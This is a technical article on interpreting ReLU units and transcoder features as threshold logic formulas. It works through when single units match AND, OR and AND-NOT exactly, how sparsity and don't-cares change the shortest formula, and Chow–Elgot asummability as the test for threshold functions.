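# Reading learned feature interactions as threshold logic: when ReLU units match AND, OR and AND-NOT formulas

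## What does it mean to read a neural unit as a logic formula?

A neural network consists of many small units, each of which adds up numbers and passes one number on. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, often describe a unit in terms of logic, writing that it "fires on A and B", "on A or B", or "on A but not C". Such a description replaces arithmetic on amounts with a statement about what is true or false, and it can match the unit's behavior completely, roughly or hardly at all. How well it matches depends on the unit's weights and on what the writer meant by the description, which writers often leave unstated.

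### Units, features and superposition

The unit in question is the ReLU unit (short for "rectified linear unit"). It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias

The sum z is the pre-activation. Inputs with positive weights raise z, and inputs with negative weights lower it. If the bias is negative, the weighted inputs must add up to more than the bias's magnitude before the unit outputs anything above zero.

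The inputs here are features, which are properties of the network's input that the network represents with a strength of zero or more, such as "the text is French". The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit of its own. It uses the third, without a strong commitment to it. It also notes that "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat + car" looks like a mixture of two. Reading a unit as logic requires a similar decision about which properties to treat as single letters and which to treat as formulas built from them.

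Most features are off most of the time. For example, few texts are in French, and fewer mention a particular chemist. This sparsity lets a network represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes several others look faintly active. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, because overlapping features are seldom on together and a ReLU with a negative bias cuts off small amounts of noise. Because of superposition, a single unit of a trained network often responds to several unrelated properties, so the letters A, B and C in a logical description rarely stand for individual units.

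Researchers therefore get the letters for their formulas from auxiliary networks. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations at one point as a combination of a few directions from a large set. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block (the part of a language model's layer that holds the units) and predicts the block's output, using a wide layer in which few features are active at once. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), every transcoder feature is itself a ReLU unit. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one's pre-activation is its activation times a fixed weight, the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads. A logical description summarises these weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to trace a computation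 on one prompt. It holds the model's attention pattern fixed, so that each feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions.

An example from Dunefsky and colleagues shows why it is natural to describe feature interactions with logical words. Suppose that a feature for Polish surnames switches on a later feature in one text. If English surnames would also switch it on, the description needs an OR. If the later feature stays off in some texts where the Polish-surname feature is on, the description needs an AND or an AND-NOT.

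There is some reason to doubt the features that a formula uses as variables. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that, in late layers, around half or more of all feature activations came from features that each track a single unit of the original network. The remaining features varied more between training runs and matched the original block's local behaviour poorly. A formula over these remaining features may be true of the transcoder but depend a good deal on the training run that produced it.

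### Gates and threshold functions

A Boolean function takes inputs that are 0 (false) or 1 (true) and returns 0 or 1. Four of them matter most here. "a AND b" is true when both inputs are true, "a OR b" when at least one is, "NOT a" when a is false, and "a AND NOT b", or "a but not b", when a is true and b is false.

AND, OR, NOT and AND-NOT are all threshold functions, meaning each is true exactly when some weighted sum of the inputs passes a cutoff. The condition can be a + b > 1.5 for AND, a + b > 0.5 for OR, −a > −0.5 for NOT, and a − b > 0.5 for AND-NOT. Some Boolean functions have no such condition; the standard example is "exactly one of a and b".

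A ReLU unit's output is positive exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds the negative of its bias. So if its inputs are all 0 or 1, its firing pattern, the yes-or-no function that records when the output is positive, is a threshold function whatever the weights are. Every Boolean function can be written as a formula in AND, OR and NOT, so a formula for the unit's firing on 0/1 inputs always exists, and merely finding one tells a researcher very little. The useful information is which formula it is, how short it is, and whether it still holds on the inputs the network actually receives.

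### From all-or-none units to amounts

The idea of treating units as formulas goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Their units were idealised nerve cells, and their argument depends on the assumption that a cell's activity is "all-or-none", meaning that at each time step it either fires or does not. A cell fires when enough of its excitatory connections are active and none of its inhibitory ones is. They drew small nets for OR, AND and AND-NOT, and proved that a formula describes the behaviour of every net without loops. They could also build a net for any formula that is false when all its inputs are false. They could not build plain NOT, which must be true when its input is false, because their thresholds are positive and so no cell fires without input. A ReLU unit with a positive bias can compute NOT. For example, max(0,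 1 − a) is 1 when a is 0, and 0 when a is 1.

The larger difference is in the output. If a unit can output only 0 or 1, a formula for when it fires describes everything later units can receive from it. A ReLU unit outputs zero or a positive number of any size, so two ReLU units that fire on the same inputs can affect later units quite differently.

### One unit, eight inputs

Features a and b excite the unit ReLU(1.0a + 0.8b − 1.2c − 0.5), and feature c inhibits it. Because of the bias, the unit is active only when the weighted sum of the features exceeds 0.5. If each feature is either off (0) or fully on (1), there are eight possible inputs.

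| a | b | c | pre-activation | output | at least two of a, b, not-c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | true |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.7 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | true |

**The value reading** is the claim that the unit's output equals a formula, up to one scale factor. No formula fits the example unit in this sense, because a formula times a constant k takes only the values 0 and k, while the unit takes four different values above zero. Other units do fit. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) is exactly "a AND b" on 0/1 inputs, and *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) uses it in its constructions. No single ReLU unit computes OR exactly.

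This failure affects any unit that reads the output. If the example unit's output y feeds into a second unit, ReLU(y − 0.4), the second unit fires only where y is 0.5 or 1.3, which happens when a is on alone or with b. Its firing pattern is "a AND NOT c", which no longer depends on b. Raising the second unit's threshold from 0.4 to 1 changes the pattern to "a AND b AND NOT c". Neither result could come from the first unit's firing pattern alone. Restoring an all-or-none signal takes an extra ReLU gate. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes that two ReLU gates can simulate one threshold gate when the inputs come from a discrete set. In this example, subtracting ReLU(z − 0.1) from ReLU(z) and multiplying by ten gives exactly 1 on each of the four firing rows and 0 on the rest.

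**The firing reading** is the weaker claim that the unit's output is above zero exactly when the formula is true. The last column of the table shows that this holds for the example unit and the formula "at least two of a, b, not-c". That formula can be written with the usual gates as (a AND b) OR (a AND NOT c) OR (b AND NOT c).

The unit outputs 0.1 on the last row, where all three features are on. The simpler formula that most people would probably write from the weights, "a or b, but not c", is therefore wrong on that row. It would be right for a cell with the absolute inhibition that McCulloch and Pitts assumed, in which one active inhibitory connection prevents firing. In a ReLU unit, inhibition is subtraction, and a and b together outweigh c. McCulloch and Pitts also considered inhibition that only raises the threshold, and proved that nets of either kind can reproduce each other's behaviour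 apart from timing. Their proof allows extra cells, so it does not show that single units of the two kinds are equivalent.

**The approximate reading** gives a formula that matches the unit's firing or its values, up to a stated error, on a stated set or distribution of inputs. "(a OR b) AND NOT c" is a good approximate reading of firing because it is right on the seven rows, out of eight, that have at most two features on.

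The formula that best matches the unit's output values depends on how often each row occurs. If all eight rows count equally, and error is measured by squared differences after choosing the best scale factor, the best formula is "a AND b AND NOT c", because the unit's output of 1.3 on that row is much larger than its other outputs. This formula leaves 17% of the unit's total squared output unexplained, compared with 41% for the formula that exactly matches when the unit fires. If the weights stay the same but the features are sparse, each on independently one time in ten, inputs with both a and b on become rare. Then "a AND b AND NOT c" leaves 64% unexplained, and the best formula is "(a OR b) AND NOT c", which leaves 20%.

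Superposition also produces approximate readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a network stores two 0/1 features, f and g, as the single number f − g. A ReLU unit applied to that number recovers f unless both features are on. If each is on independently with probability p, both are on with probability p², or one time in ten thousand when p is 0.01. For all four combinations of inputs, the unit computes exactly "f AND NOT g". Both descriptions are defensible, but a researcher who reports the AND-NOT as a meaningful exclusion may have found only a side effect of two features sharing a dimension.

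### What a faithful reading has to specify

Such descriptions are usually praised as "faithful", but that is too vague to check unless we specify which output the formula matches, on which inputs, and with what error.

A formula can describe different aspects of a unit's output, most obviously whether the unit fires or what value it takes, and "fires" can itself be defined in more than one way. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, turn activations into yes-or-no masks and then search for formulas in AND, OR and NOT that fit the masks. The later *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) counts a unit as firing when its activation lies in a chosen range. For the example unit, a range that begins just above 0 gives "at least two of a, b, not-c", and a range that begins at 1 gives "a AND b AND NOT c".

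A formula over transcoder features describes the transcoder itself, and describes the original network only as far as the transcoder resembles it. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder for the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model, the most likely next word-piece matched the original's on about half of their test prompts. For a single prompt, they can add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they say this does not guarantee the same mechanism. They test for that separately by perturbing both models and comparing the responses, and they call agreement under these tests "mechanistic faithfulness". Shi and colleagues put it at the top of a six-level scale of claims about features, whose lowest level is that a feature is statistically present. McCulloch and Pitts raised a similar concern in 1943, after showing that a fictitious net with fixed thresholds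 could stand in for a real one whose thresholds drift and whose connections change with learning. They wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

The truth table covers only the eight points where each input is 0 or 1, but real features come in degrees. In the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, a feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes any strength between 0 and 1. If a = 0.4 and the other inputs are 0, the example unit's pre-activation is −0.1, so it outputs 0 although the formula is true when a is on and c is off. If a = 1, c = 0.3 and b = 0, it outputs 0.14, although the formula is false when a and c are on without b. Adler and colleagues found strong evidence of what they call soft Boolean logic in small trained networks, where a unit computes something like ReLU(x + y − b) on real-valued inputs, with the constant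 b sized to suit the variables. A formula that is exact on 0 and 1 can still be a useful description of such a unit, but it is approximate and should be reported with its error.

One natural measure of the error is the share of all 0/1 inputs on which two functions disagree. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) uses this truth-table error for learned Boolean functions. The error between "(a OR b) AND NOT c" and the example unit's firing is one in eight. If each feature is independently on one time in ten, the two disagree only one time in a thousand.

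That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because low error rates are easy to get when features are sparse. If each feature is on one time in a hundred, the formula "never" is wrong about the example unit on only 2% of inputs. Mu and Andreas avoid this problem by using intersection over union, which is the number of inputs on which both the formula and the unit are active, divided by the number on which at least one of them is. "Never" then scores zero, while "(a OR b) AND NOT c" scores 0.75 on the eight rows of the table and above 0.99 when each feature is on one time in ten. The score still doesn't depend on the size of the output, so the row where the unit outputs 0.1 counts as much as the one where it outputs 1.3.

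## When does a ReLU unit equal a logic gate exactly?

The value reading holds when a unit outputs zero wherever the formula is false and one fixed positive number wherever it is true. A single unit can do this for a few familiar gates, but not for OR or any other formula that is true on several combinations of the inputs it depends on, because a ReLU unit's output keeps increasing as its total input rises past the threshold.

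### Gates that fit in one unit

The table gives the pre-activations of three units on all four combinations of two on/off inputs. NOR means "neither x₁ nor x₂".

| x₁ | x₂ | AND: x₁ + x₂ − 1 | AND-NOT: x₁ − x₂ | NOR: 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each column has only one positive entry, which is 1, so these units match their gates exactly: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is AND, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is "x₁ AND NOT x₂", and ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is NOR.

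AND extends to k inputs as ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1)), which Ghoukasian and Kratsios verify by considering two cases. If all k inputs are on, the pre-activation is k − (k − 1) = 1. If at least one is off, the sum is at most k − 1, so the pre-activation is at most 0.

All of these gates are ANDs of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. NOR, for instance, is "NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂". A ReLU unit computes any of these gates exactly if each plain variable has weight 1, each negated variable has weight −1, and the bias is 1 minus the number of plain variables. For example, "a AND b AND NOT c" is ReLU(a + b − c − 1). The pre-activation is 1 when every literal is true, and each false literal lowers it by 1.

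*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) applies this recipe with one literal for every input, so that each unit fires on a single row of the truth table. If a layer has one such unit per row, exactly one unit is on for any input, and the next layer adds up the units for the rows where the desired function is true. This works for any Boolean function but requires up to 2ᵐ units for m inputs. Mukherjee and Basu (2017) had already used single-row units in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* to show that one layer and a weighted sum can produce any assignment of real numbers to the rows. Every unit in such a layer has an exact logical reading, but together these readings only restate the truth table, so exact readings of single units don't guarantee a short explanation of the layer.

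### Why OR and XOR do not fit

Suppose that a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b outputs 0 when both inputs are off, and outputs some positive number k when exactly one is on. The first condition means that b ≤ 0. The second means that w₁ + b = k and w₂ + b = k, so both weights equal k − b. With both inputs on, the pre-activation is then

2(k − b) + b = 2k − b,

which is at least 2k because b is not positive. OR requires the output k on that row. XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its inputs is on, requires 0. The unit therefore computes neither. Ghoukasian and Kratsios give this proof with k = 1 and any number of inputs, by looking at two of them while the rest are off. Allowing a scale factor k, as the value reading does, makes no difference.

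The mismatch is much smaller for OR. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows of the truth table, so it fires exactly when OR is true, but it outputs 2 instead of 1 when both inputs are on. No single ReLU unit can fire exactly when XOR is true. If ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) is silent with both inputs off and fires on each input alone, then b ≤ 0, while w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is therefore positive, and w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large because b ≤ 0. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are on, where XOR is false.

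*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) lists all sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs in a table. A single ReLU unit can equal ten of them up to scale: the two constants, the four literals, and the four functions that are true on exactly one row of the truth table. It cannot equal the other six, which are XOR, its negation, and the four functions that are true on three rows, including OR and "not both".

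### A unit with two values fires on one combination

The pattern in that list holds for any number of inputs. Suppose a unit has at least two inputs with nonzero weights, and each of those inputs can be 0 or 1 regardless of the others. If the unit's output takes exactly two values, it is above zero on exactly one combination of those inputs, so the unit equals a constant times an AND of literals.

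The proof starts from the input combination with the highest pre-activation, M. This combination has every input with a positive weight on and every input with a negative weight off. Changing input i from this setting lowers the pre-activation by |wᵢ|, where wᵢ is its weight, and changing several inputs lowers it by the sum of their weights' absolute values.

If M is zero or less, the unit never fires and its output has only one value. So let M be positive, and suppose the unit also fires on a combination other than the highest one. The two combinations differ in at least one input, say i. Starting from the highest combination, changing input i alone lowers the pre-activation by no more than changing all the inputs that differ, so the unit still fires. Its output is then M − |wᵢ|, which is positive but smaller than M.

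So the unit has two different positive outputs, and it must also have a third value. If it outputs zero on some combination, that is the third value. If it fires on every combination, also changing a second input j gives a smaller output, M − |wᵢ| − |wⱼ|. A unit with exactly two values therefore fires only at its highest point, where its output is M.

The condition of at least two inputs is there because of units like ReLU(2a + 1), which fires for both values of a, outputting 1 when a = 0 and 3 when a = 1.

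The proof also gives a test that needs no truth table. A unit is a scaled AND of literals exactly when M is positive and at most the smallest |wᵢ|, because changing any one input must bring the output from M to zero. The example unit from the previous section, ReLU(1.0a + 0.8b − 1.2c − 0.5), fails because M = 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 and the smallest |wᵢ| is 0.8. Lowering its bias from −0.5 to −1.0 reduces M to 0.8, which makes the unit exactly 0.8 times "a AND b AND NOT c", even though its three weights differ.

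Exact ANDs therefore don't need finely tuned weights. The standard form ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), however, is at the edge of the permitted range, since M and the smallest weight are both 1. If training raised its bias to −0.9, it would output 0.1 whenever only one input was on. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is more robust. It outputs only 0.5 when both inputs are on, but its pre-activation is at least 0.5 away from zero on every row of the truth table.

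Exactness gets harder to reach as the number of inputs grows. Up to scale, a single unit can equal 3ⁿ + 1 different functions of n inputs, because each input can appear plainly, appear negated or be absent, and the function that is always zero adds one more. That is 28 of the 256 functions of three inputs and 82 of the 65,536 functions of four. Small stray weights also make exactness harder. A unit that has large weights on two features and a weight of 0.01 on a third can be exactly two-valued only if M is at most 0.01, which leaves it almost no output. Learned units tend to have many small weights, so the value reading will usually be approximate at best.

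Li and colleagues arrive at nearly the same condition. They call a unit "Boolean neuronally representable" if it takes at most two values over all 0/1 inputs, since a unit with three values has no one-to-one translation into true and false. This condition is looser than the value reading because it also admits constant units and units such as ReLU(2a + 1), whose lower value is not zero. The theorem shows that, for units with two or more free inputs, the looser condition adds only units that never fire.

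Their appendix shows that a ReLU unit easily fails the criterion. A unit with no bias and two unequal positive weights fails because it outputs zero when both inputs are off and a different positive value for each input alone. For a unit with n random weights, no bias, and positive and negative weights equally likely, they prove that the probability of failure is at least 1 − (n + 2)/2ⁿ, or about 98.8% with ten inputs.

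With the theorem, we can replace this bound with an exact figure. With no bias, M is the sum of the positive weights, so a unit with two or more positive weights fails. A unit passes only if all its weights are negative, or if exactly one is positive and that weight is the smallest in absolute value. Each case has probability 1/2ⁿ, so a random unit with ten inputs passes about one time in 500, and half of the units that pass never fire. Training changes this rate somewhat, as about one hidden unit in five passed in the networks that Li and colleagues trained.

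The theorem often does not apply in deeper layers, because a unit's inputs there are the outputs of earlier units and cannot vary independently. Li and colleagues account for this by evaluating each layer only on the values that reach it. A second-layer unit can then have just two output values while firing on several combinations of its inputs, which is how networks build the gates that a single unit cannot match.

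### Repairing OR with a second unit

Let s be the number of inputs that are on. Ghoukasian and Kratsios compute OR as

OR = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

If s is 0, both terms are 0. If s is 1 or more, the difference is s − (s − 1) = 1. The first unit's output grows with every active input, and the second unit cancels the growth after the first active input.

The OR exists only in the difference between the two units, which the next layer computes through its weights. The first unit outputs the count s, and the second fires when at least two inputs are on, so a researcher who labelled the units one at a time would not find the OR. Ghoukasian and Kratsios therefore attach logical meanings to small groups of units and do not claim that every unit has its own meaning. The label for a pair of units can also depend on the next layer's weights. The same two units give XOR for two inputs if the next layer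 computes ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1), which is 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2.

A single ReLU unit can output OR if its input comes from another ReLU unit. In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, Bates (2026) sets a network's weights by hand so that it simulates a given Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The library's OR is ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)), in which the inner unit computes NOR and the outer unit negates it. This requires an extra layer, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because the outer unit only computes NOT of a single input.

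The side-by-side repair works for every threshold function, as Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, prove. Suppose that the weights and the cutoff are whole numbers, and let z be the weighted sum minus the cutoff, so that the function is true when z ≥ 0. On 0/1 inputs z is a whole number too, which means that it is either at least 0 or at most −1. Then

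ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

is (z + 1) − z = 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. OR is the special case z = s − 1.

The example unit fires when at least two of a, b and not-c are true, so the whole-number condition is a + b − c − 1 ≥ 0. The pair is therefore ReLU(a + b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which is exactly 1 on the four rows where the example unit fires and 0 on the other four.

The previous section repaired the same unit with its original weights, by subtracting ReLU(z − 0.1) and multiplying the result by ten. That repair and the whole-number version are both exact on clean inputs, but the original-weight version is more sensitive to interference. Its output rises from 0 to 1 while the pre-activation rises by only 0.1, so it multiplies an error within that range by ten. The whole-number version spreads the same rise over a pre-activation range of 1, so it doesn't amplify the error.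 On the row where the example unit only just fires, an error of −0.05 in the pre-activation therefore lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 in the original-weight version, but only to 0.95 in the whole-number version.

Whole-number weights can reproduce any threshold function on 0/1 inputs, a result that Saburo Muroga published in 1971 and that Krishnan and Mossel rely on. Any unit with a correct firing reading on 0/1 inputs can therefore be given a correct value reading by adding one extra unit. However, for m inputs the weights may have to be as large as about 2 to the power m log m. A gap of 1 is tiny compared with weights that large, so the repair sometimes demands great numerical precision.

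These identities hold only when the inputs are 0 or 1. On such inputs, max(0, x₁, x₂) equals OR, and two ReLU units in a single layer are enough to compute it. Mukherjee and Basu prove that if the inputs can be any real numbers, no weighted sum of a single layer of ReLU units computes this function, however wide the layer. Feature strengths are never negative, though, and for two nonnegative inputs ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) does equal the maximum. This formula and ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂, both match OR exactly on 0/1 inputs, but they can differ on other inputs. When both inputs are 0.5, the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.

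### What sparsity changes

The theorem's proof moves from one input combination to its neighbours, so it works only if those neighbours can occur. Sparsity can rule them out. If x₁ and x₂ are never on together, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) never outputs 2, so the unit is exactly OR.

A Turing machine's next step depends on its current state and the symbol it is reading, so Bates's network has one AND unit for every pair of a state and a symbol. The machine is in one state and reads one symbol at a time, so exactly one of these units fires, and the next layer can compute any OR of them by addition. An OR of ANDs normally takes three layers in Bates's library, but it takes two when at most one AND can be true.

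Learned features are seldom guaranteed to be mutually exclusive. "The text is French" and "the text is German" are nearly exclusive, but a French article that quotes a German poem may activate both. If two features are each on independently one time in a hundred, both are on in about 0.5% of the cases where at least one is, so OR describes the unit's values well. The approximation gets worse as the unit has more inputs, even if each feature is rare. For an OR of fifty such features, two or more are on in about 23% of the cases where the unit fires, and the output is then at least twice what it should be.

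Sparsity also makes different formulas indistinguishable. OR and XOR differ only when both features are on, so if x₁ and x₂ never occur together, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equals both exactly on every input that occurs.

The example unit shows how the formula changes as the inputs become less sparse. An input is s-sparse if at most s of its features are on. Earlier, s meant the number of inputs to one gate.

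| Allowed inputs | A shortest formula for when the unit fires | An input on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1-sparse | a OR b | a and c on |
| 2-sparse | (a OR b) AND NOT c | a, b and c on |
| all eight | at least two of a, b, not-c | none |

On 1-sparse inputs, feature c has no effect on the unit's output, even though its weight is the largest of the three in magnitude. It lowers the pre-activation only when it is on, and a and b are then off, so the output is zero anyway. On 2-sparse inputs, c appears to turn the unit off regardless of the other features, because a or b can be on with c, but never both.

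Each shorter formula is correct on its own set of inputs, and "(a OR b) AND NOT c" is easier to understand than the majority rule it replaces. The formulas describe only whether the unit fires. Even on 2-sparse inputs, the unit has three different positive outputs, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.3, so no logic formula gives its values.

### Don't-cares

Circuit designers call input combinations "don't-cares" when the formula's output on them does not matter. In the truth table, a designer writes 1 where the circuit must be on and 0 where it must be off, and leaves a blank where either will do. A program can then fill in the blanks with the values that make the formula shortest.

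Ghoukasian and Kratsios use Espresso, a standard program for this task. It produces formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of ANDs of literals. Espresso can start with one AND for each row marked 1. It then drops literals from these ANDs as long as none of them becomes true on a row marked 0, and afterwards removes any AND that the others make redundant.

If the example unit's table covers only 2-sparse inputs, the row with all three features on is blank. For the row with only a on, the method starts with "a AND NOT b AND NOT c". It can safely drop "NOT b", but dropping "NOT c" as well would make the AND true on the row with a and c on, which is marked 0. This leaves "a AND NOT c", and the row with only b on similarly gives "b AND NOT c". The row with both a and b on can give "a AND b", which is also true on the blank row, but the method drops it because the other two ANDs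 already cover every row marked 1. The result is "(a OR b) AND NOT c", which is false on the blank row, where the real unit fires. This mistake contradicts no marked row in the table, and avoiding it would have made the formula longer.

In *NullaNet*, Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram (2018) used don't-cares to turn the units of trained networks into logic circuits that run without looking up weights. Unlike ReLU units, their units output only two values. Listing every input combination is impractical for a unit with tens or hundreds of inputs, so they recorded only the combinations that occurred in the training data and treated all others as don't-cares. The number of recorded combinations then grows with the size of the training set rather than exponentially with the number of inputs.

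They present the treatment of unseen inputs as an advantage, because simplification typically gives an unseen combination the same output as similar combinations that did occur. That may be reasonable for a circuit that only has to classify ordinary data accurately. But it can misdescribe the original unit, whose output on an unseen combination still depends on its weights. In the example unit's table, the blank row has three neighbours that each differ from it in one feature. The unit is silent on two of them and fires on one, so a guess based on the neighbours would be "silent", but the weights make the unit fire on the blank row.

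Ghoukasian and Kratsios generated random Boolean functions that depended on at most 8 of 12 inputs, and gave Espresso only part of each truth table. The resulting formulas matched every row Espresso was given. Over the full table of 4,096 rows, they were right on 96.5% when Espresso was given 1,000 rows and 77.8% when it was given 500. With 15 inputs and 500 of 32,768 rows, accuracy fell to 65.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Random functions are far less regular than the firing pattern of a ReLU unit, so a formula for a single unit would probably be more accurate, but a perfect match on the recorded rows is still weak evidence that the formula is right on the others.

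Whether a formula can safely ignore a blank row depends on why the row is blank. In Bates's network, two states cannot be active at once as long as the network runs as designed, so a formula can ignore that combination. In a language model, a row is usually blank because the combination did not appear in a sample of text. It may still appear in a new kind of document or in a prompt written to provoke strange behaviour. Researchers also create such combinations when they force a feature on to see what it does. Someone who trusted "(a OR b) AND NOT c" might switch on c to silence the example unit, but the unit would keep firing on an input with both a and b on.

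## Which firing patterns can a single unit have?

A single unit cannot reproduce most truth tables, even if we consider only whether it fires and not how large its output is. The impossible ones include those of short formulas that a researcher could easily use as a label.

A unit's firing pattern on 0/1 inputs is always a threshold function, and the converse holds too. Take any threshold function of n inputs, together with its weights. The inputs can produce at most 2ⁿ different sums, so there is a gap between the largest sum that leaves the function false and the smallest that makes it true. Pick a number inside the gap and use its negative as the bias. A ReLU unit with the same weights then fires on exactly the right rows. (For a function that is always true or always false, a large enough bias of the right sign does the job.)

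Circuit designers studied these functions in the 1950s and 1960s to find out what one threshold gate could compute. Voting theorists asked which decision rules a weighted vote could reproduce, with voters as the inputs and a quota as the cutoff. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz (2016), in *Characterization of threshold functions*, describe how the two theories match. Some of the clearest examples come from committees.

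### Direction and strength

Turning on input i changes the pre-activation by wᵢ, regardless of the other inputs. If wᵢ is positive, this can switch the unit on but never off, and if wᵢ is negative, it can switch the unit off but never on. A function in which every input has a fixed direction like this is called unate, and every threshold function is unate. XOR is not unate, because turning on x₂ makes it true when x₁ is off and false when x₁ is on.

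If a feature seems to excite a unit in some contexts and silence it in others, its direct weight alone cannot explain both effects, so some other input must be changing along with it.

For two or three inputs, unateness is also enough. *Counting unate and balanced monotone Boolean functions* (2023) lists 14 unate functions of two inputs and 104 of three, which are exactly the numbers of threshold functions. With four inputs there are 2,170 unate functions and only 1,882 threshold functions. All 288 exceptions come from three formulas:

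- (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)
- (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄)
- (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

Renaming the inputs in these gives 3, 3 and 12 different functions, respectively. Each of those 18 functions has 16 versions, one for each choice of which inputs carry a NOT.

A stricter test is whether all the inputs can be ranked by strength. Suppose that turning an input on never makes a true formula false, replacing x with 1 − x where necessary. Then xᵢ is at least as strong as xⱼ if turning xⱼ off and xᵢ on never makes a true formula false. In a threshold function this holds whenever wᵢ ≥ wⱼ, since the exchange cannot lower the sum, so the weights put all the inputs in a single order of strength. Functions with such an order are called regular or 2-monotonic in threshold logic and complete in voting theory.

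The formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) fails this test. When only x₂ is on, turning on x₁ makes the formula true but turning on x₃ does not, so x₁ needs a larger weight than x₃. When only x₄ is on, the effects are reversed, so x₃ needs a larger weight than x₁. No set of weights can meet both requirements.

Freixas and colleagues report that ranking is sufficient for up to five inputs, but not for six or more. One of their examples is the rule for amending Canada's constitution, which requires approval from seven of the ten provinces, together holding at least half the population. On the census figures they use, seven provinces hold half the population exactly when Ontario or Quebec is among them. These two provinces rank above the other eight in strength, but no set of weights reproduces the rule. The same is true of the six-input formula "at least three inputs are on, including x₁ or x₂".

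A formula can combine a count with a requirement that particular inputs be on and still be a threshold function. In the UN Security Council, a motion needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If nobody abstains, weights of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each other member, with a quota of 39, give exactly this rule. All five permanent members and four others reach 39, but without one permanent member the rest can reach at most 38.

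### Asummability, the exact test

An input combination is a true point if the formula is true there, and a false point otherwise. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) defines a function as summable if some list of true points and an equally long list of false points, with repeats allowed, add up to the same total in every coordinate. Otherwise, the function is asummable. C. K. Chow and Calvin Elgot proved in 1961 that a Boolean function is a threshold function if and only if it is asummable.

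| Formula | Two true points | Two false points | Total of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ XOR x₂ | 10, 01 | 00, 11 | 11 |
| (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) | 1100, 0011 | 1010, 0101 | 1111 |
| at least three of six on, including x₁ or x₂ | 101100, 010011 | 110000, 001111 | 111111 |

It is easy to see why such lists rule out a unit. Suppose that a unit with weights w and bias b has the right firing pattern, and that true points y₁, …, yᵣ and false points x₁, …, xᵣ have the same total. The unit's pre-activation is positive at every true point and at most zero at every false point, so

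w·(y₁ + … + yᵣ) + rb > 0 ≥ w·(x₁ + … + xᵣ) + rb.

But the two totals are equal, so the left side and the right side are the same number, which is a contradiction.

The converse also holds. The true points are corners of a cube, and their weighted averages form a solid shape called their convex hull. The false points have a convex hull too. If the two hulls don't touch, a flat surface (a hyperplane) fits between them, and its equation supplies the weights and the cutoff. So if no weights exist, the hulls must share a point, which is both an average of true points and an average of false points. Because all the coordinates are 0 or 1, there is a shared point for which the proportions in both averages are fractions. Multiplying these proportions by a common denominator r gives whole-number counts of r true points and r false points with the same total. For XOR, the shared point is (0.5, 0.5),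 where the diagonals of the square cross.

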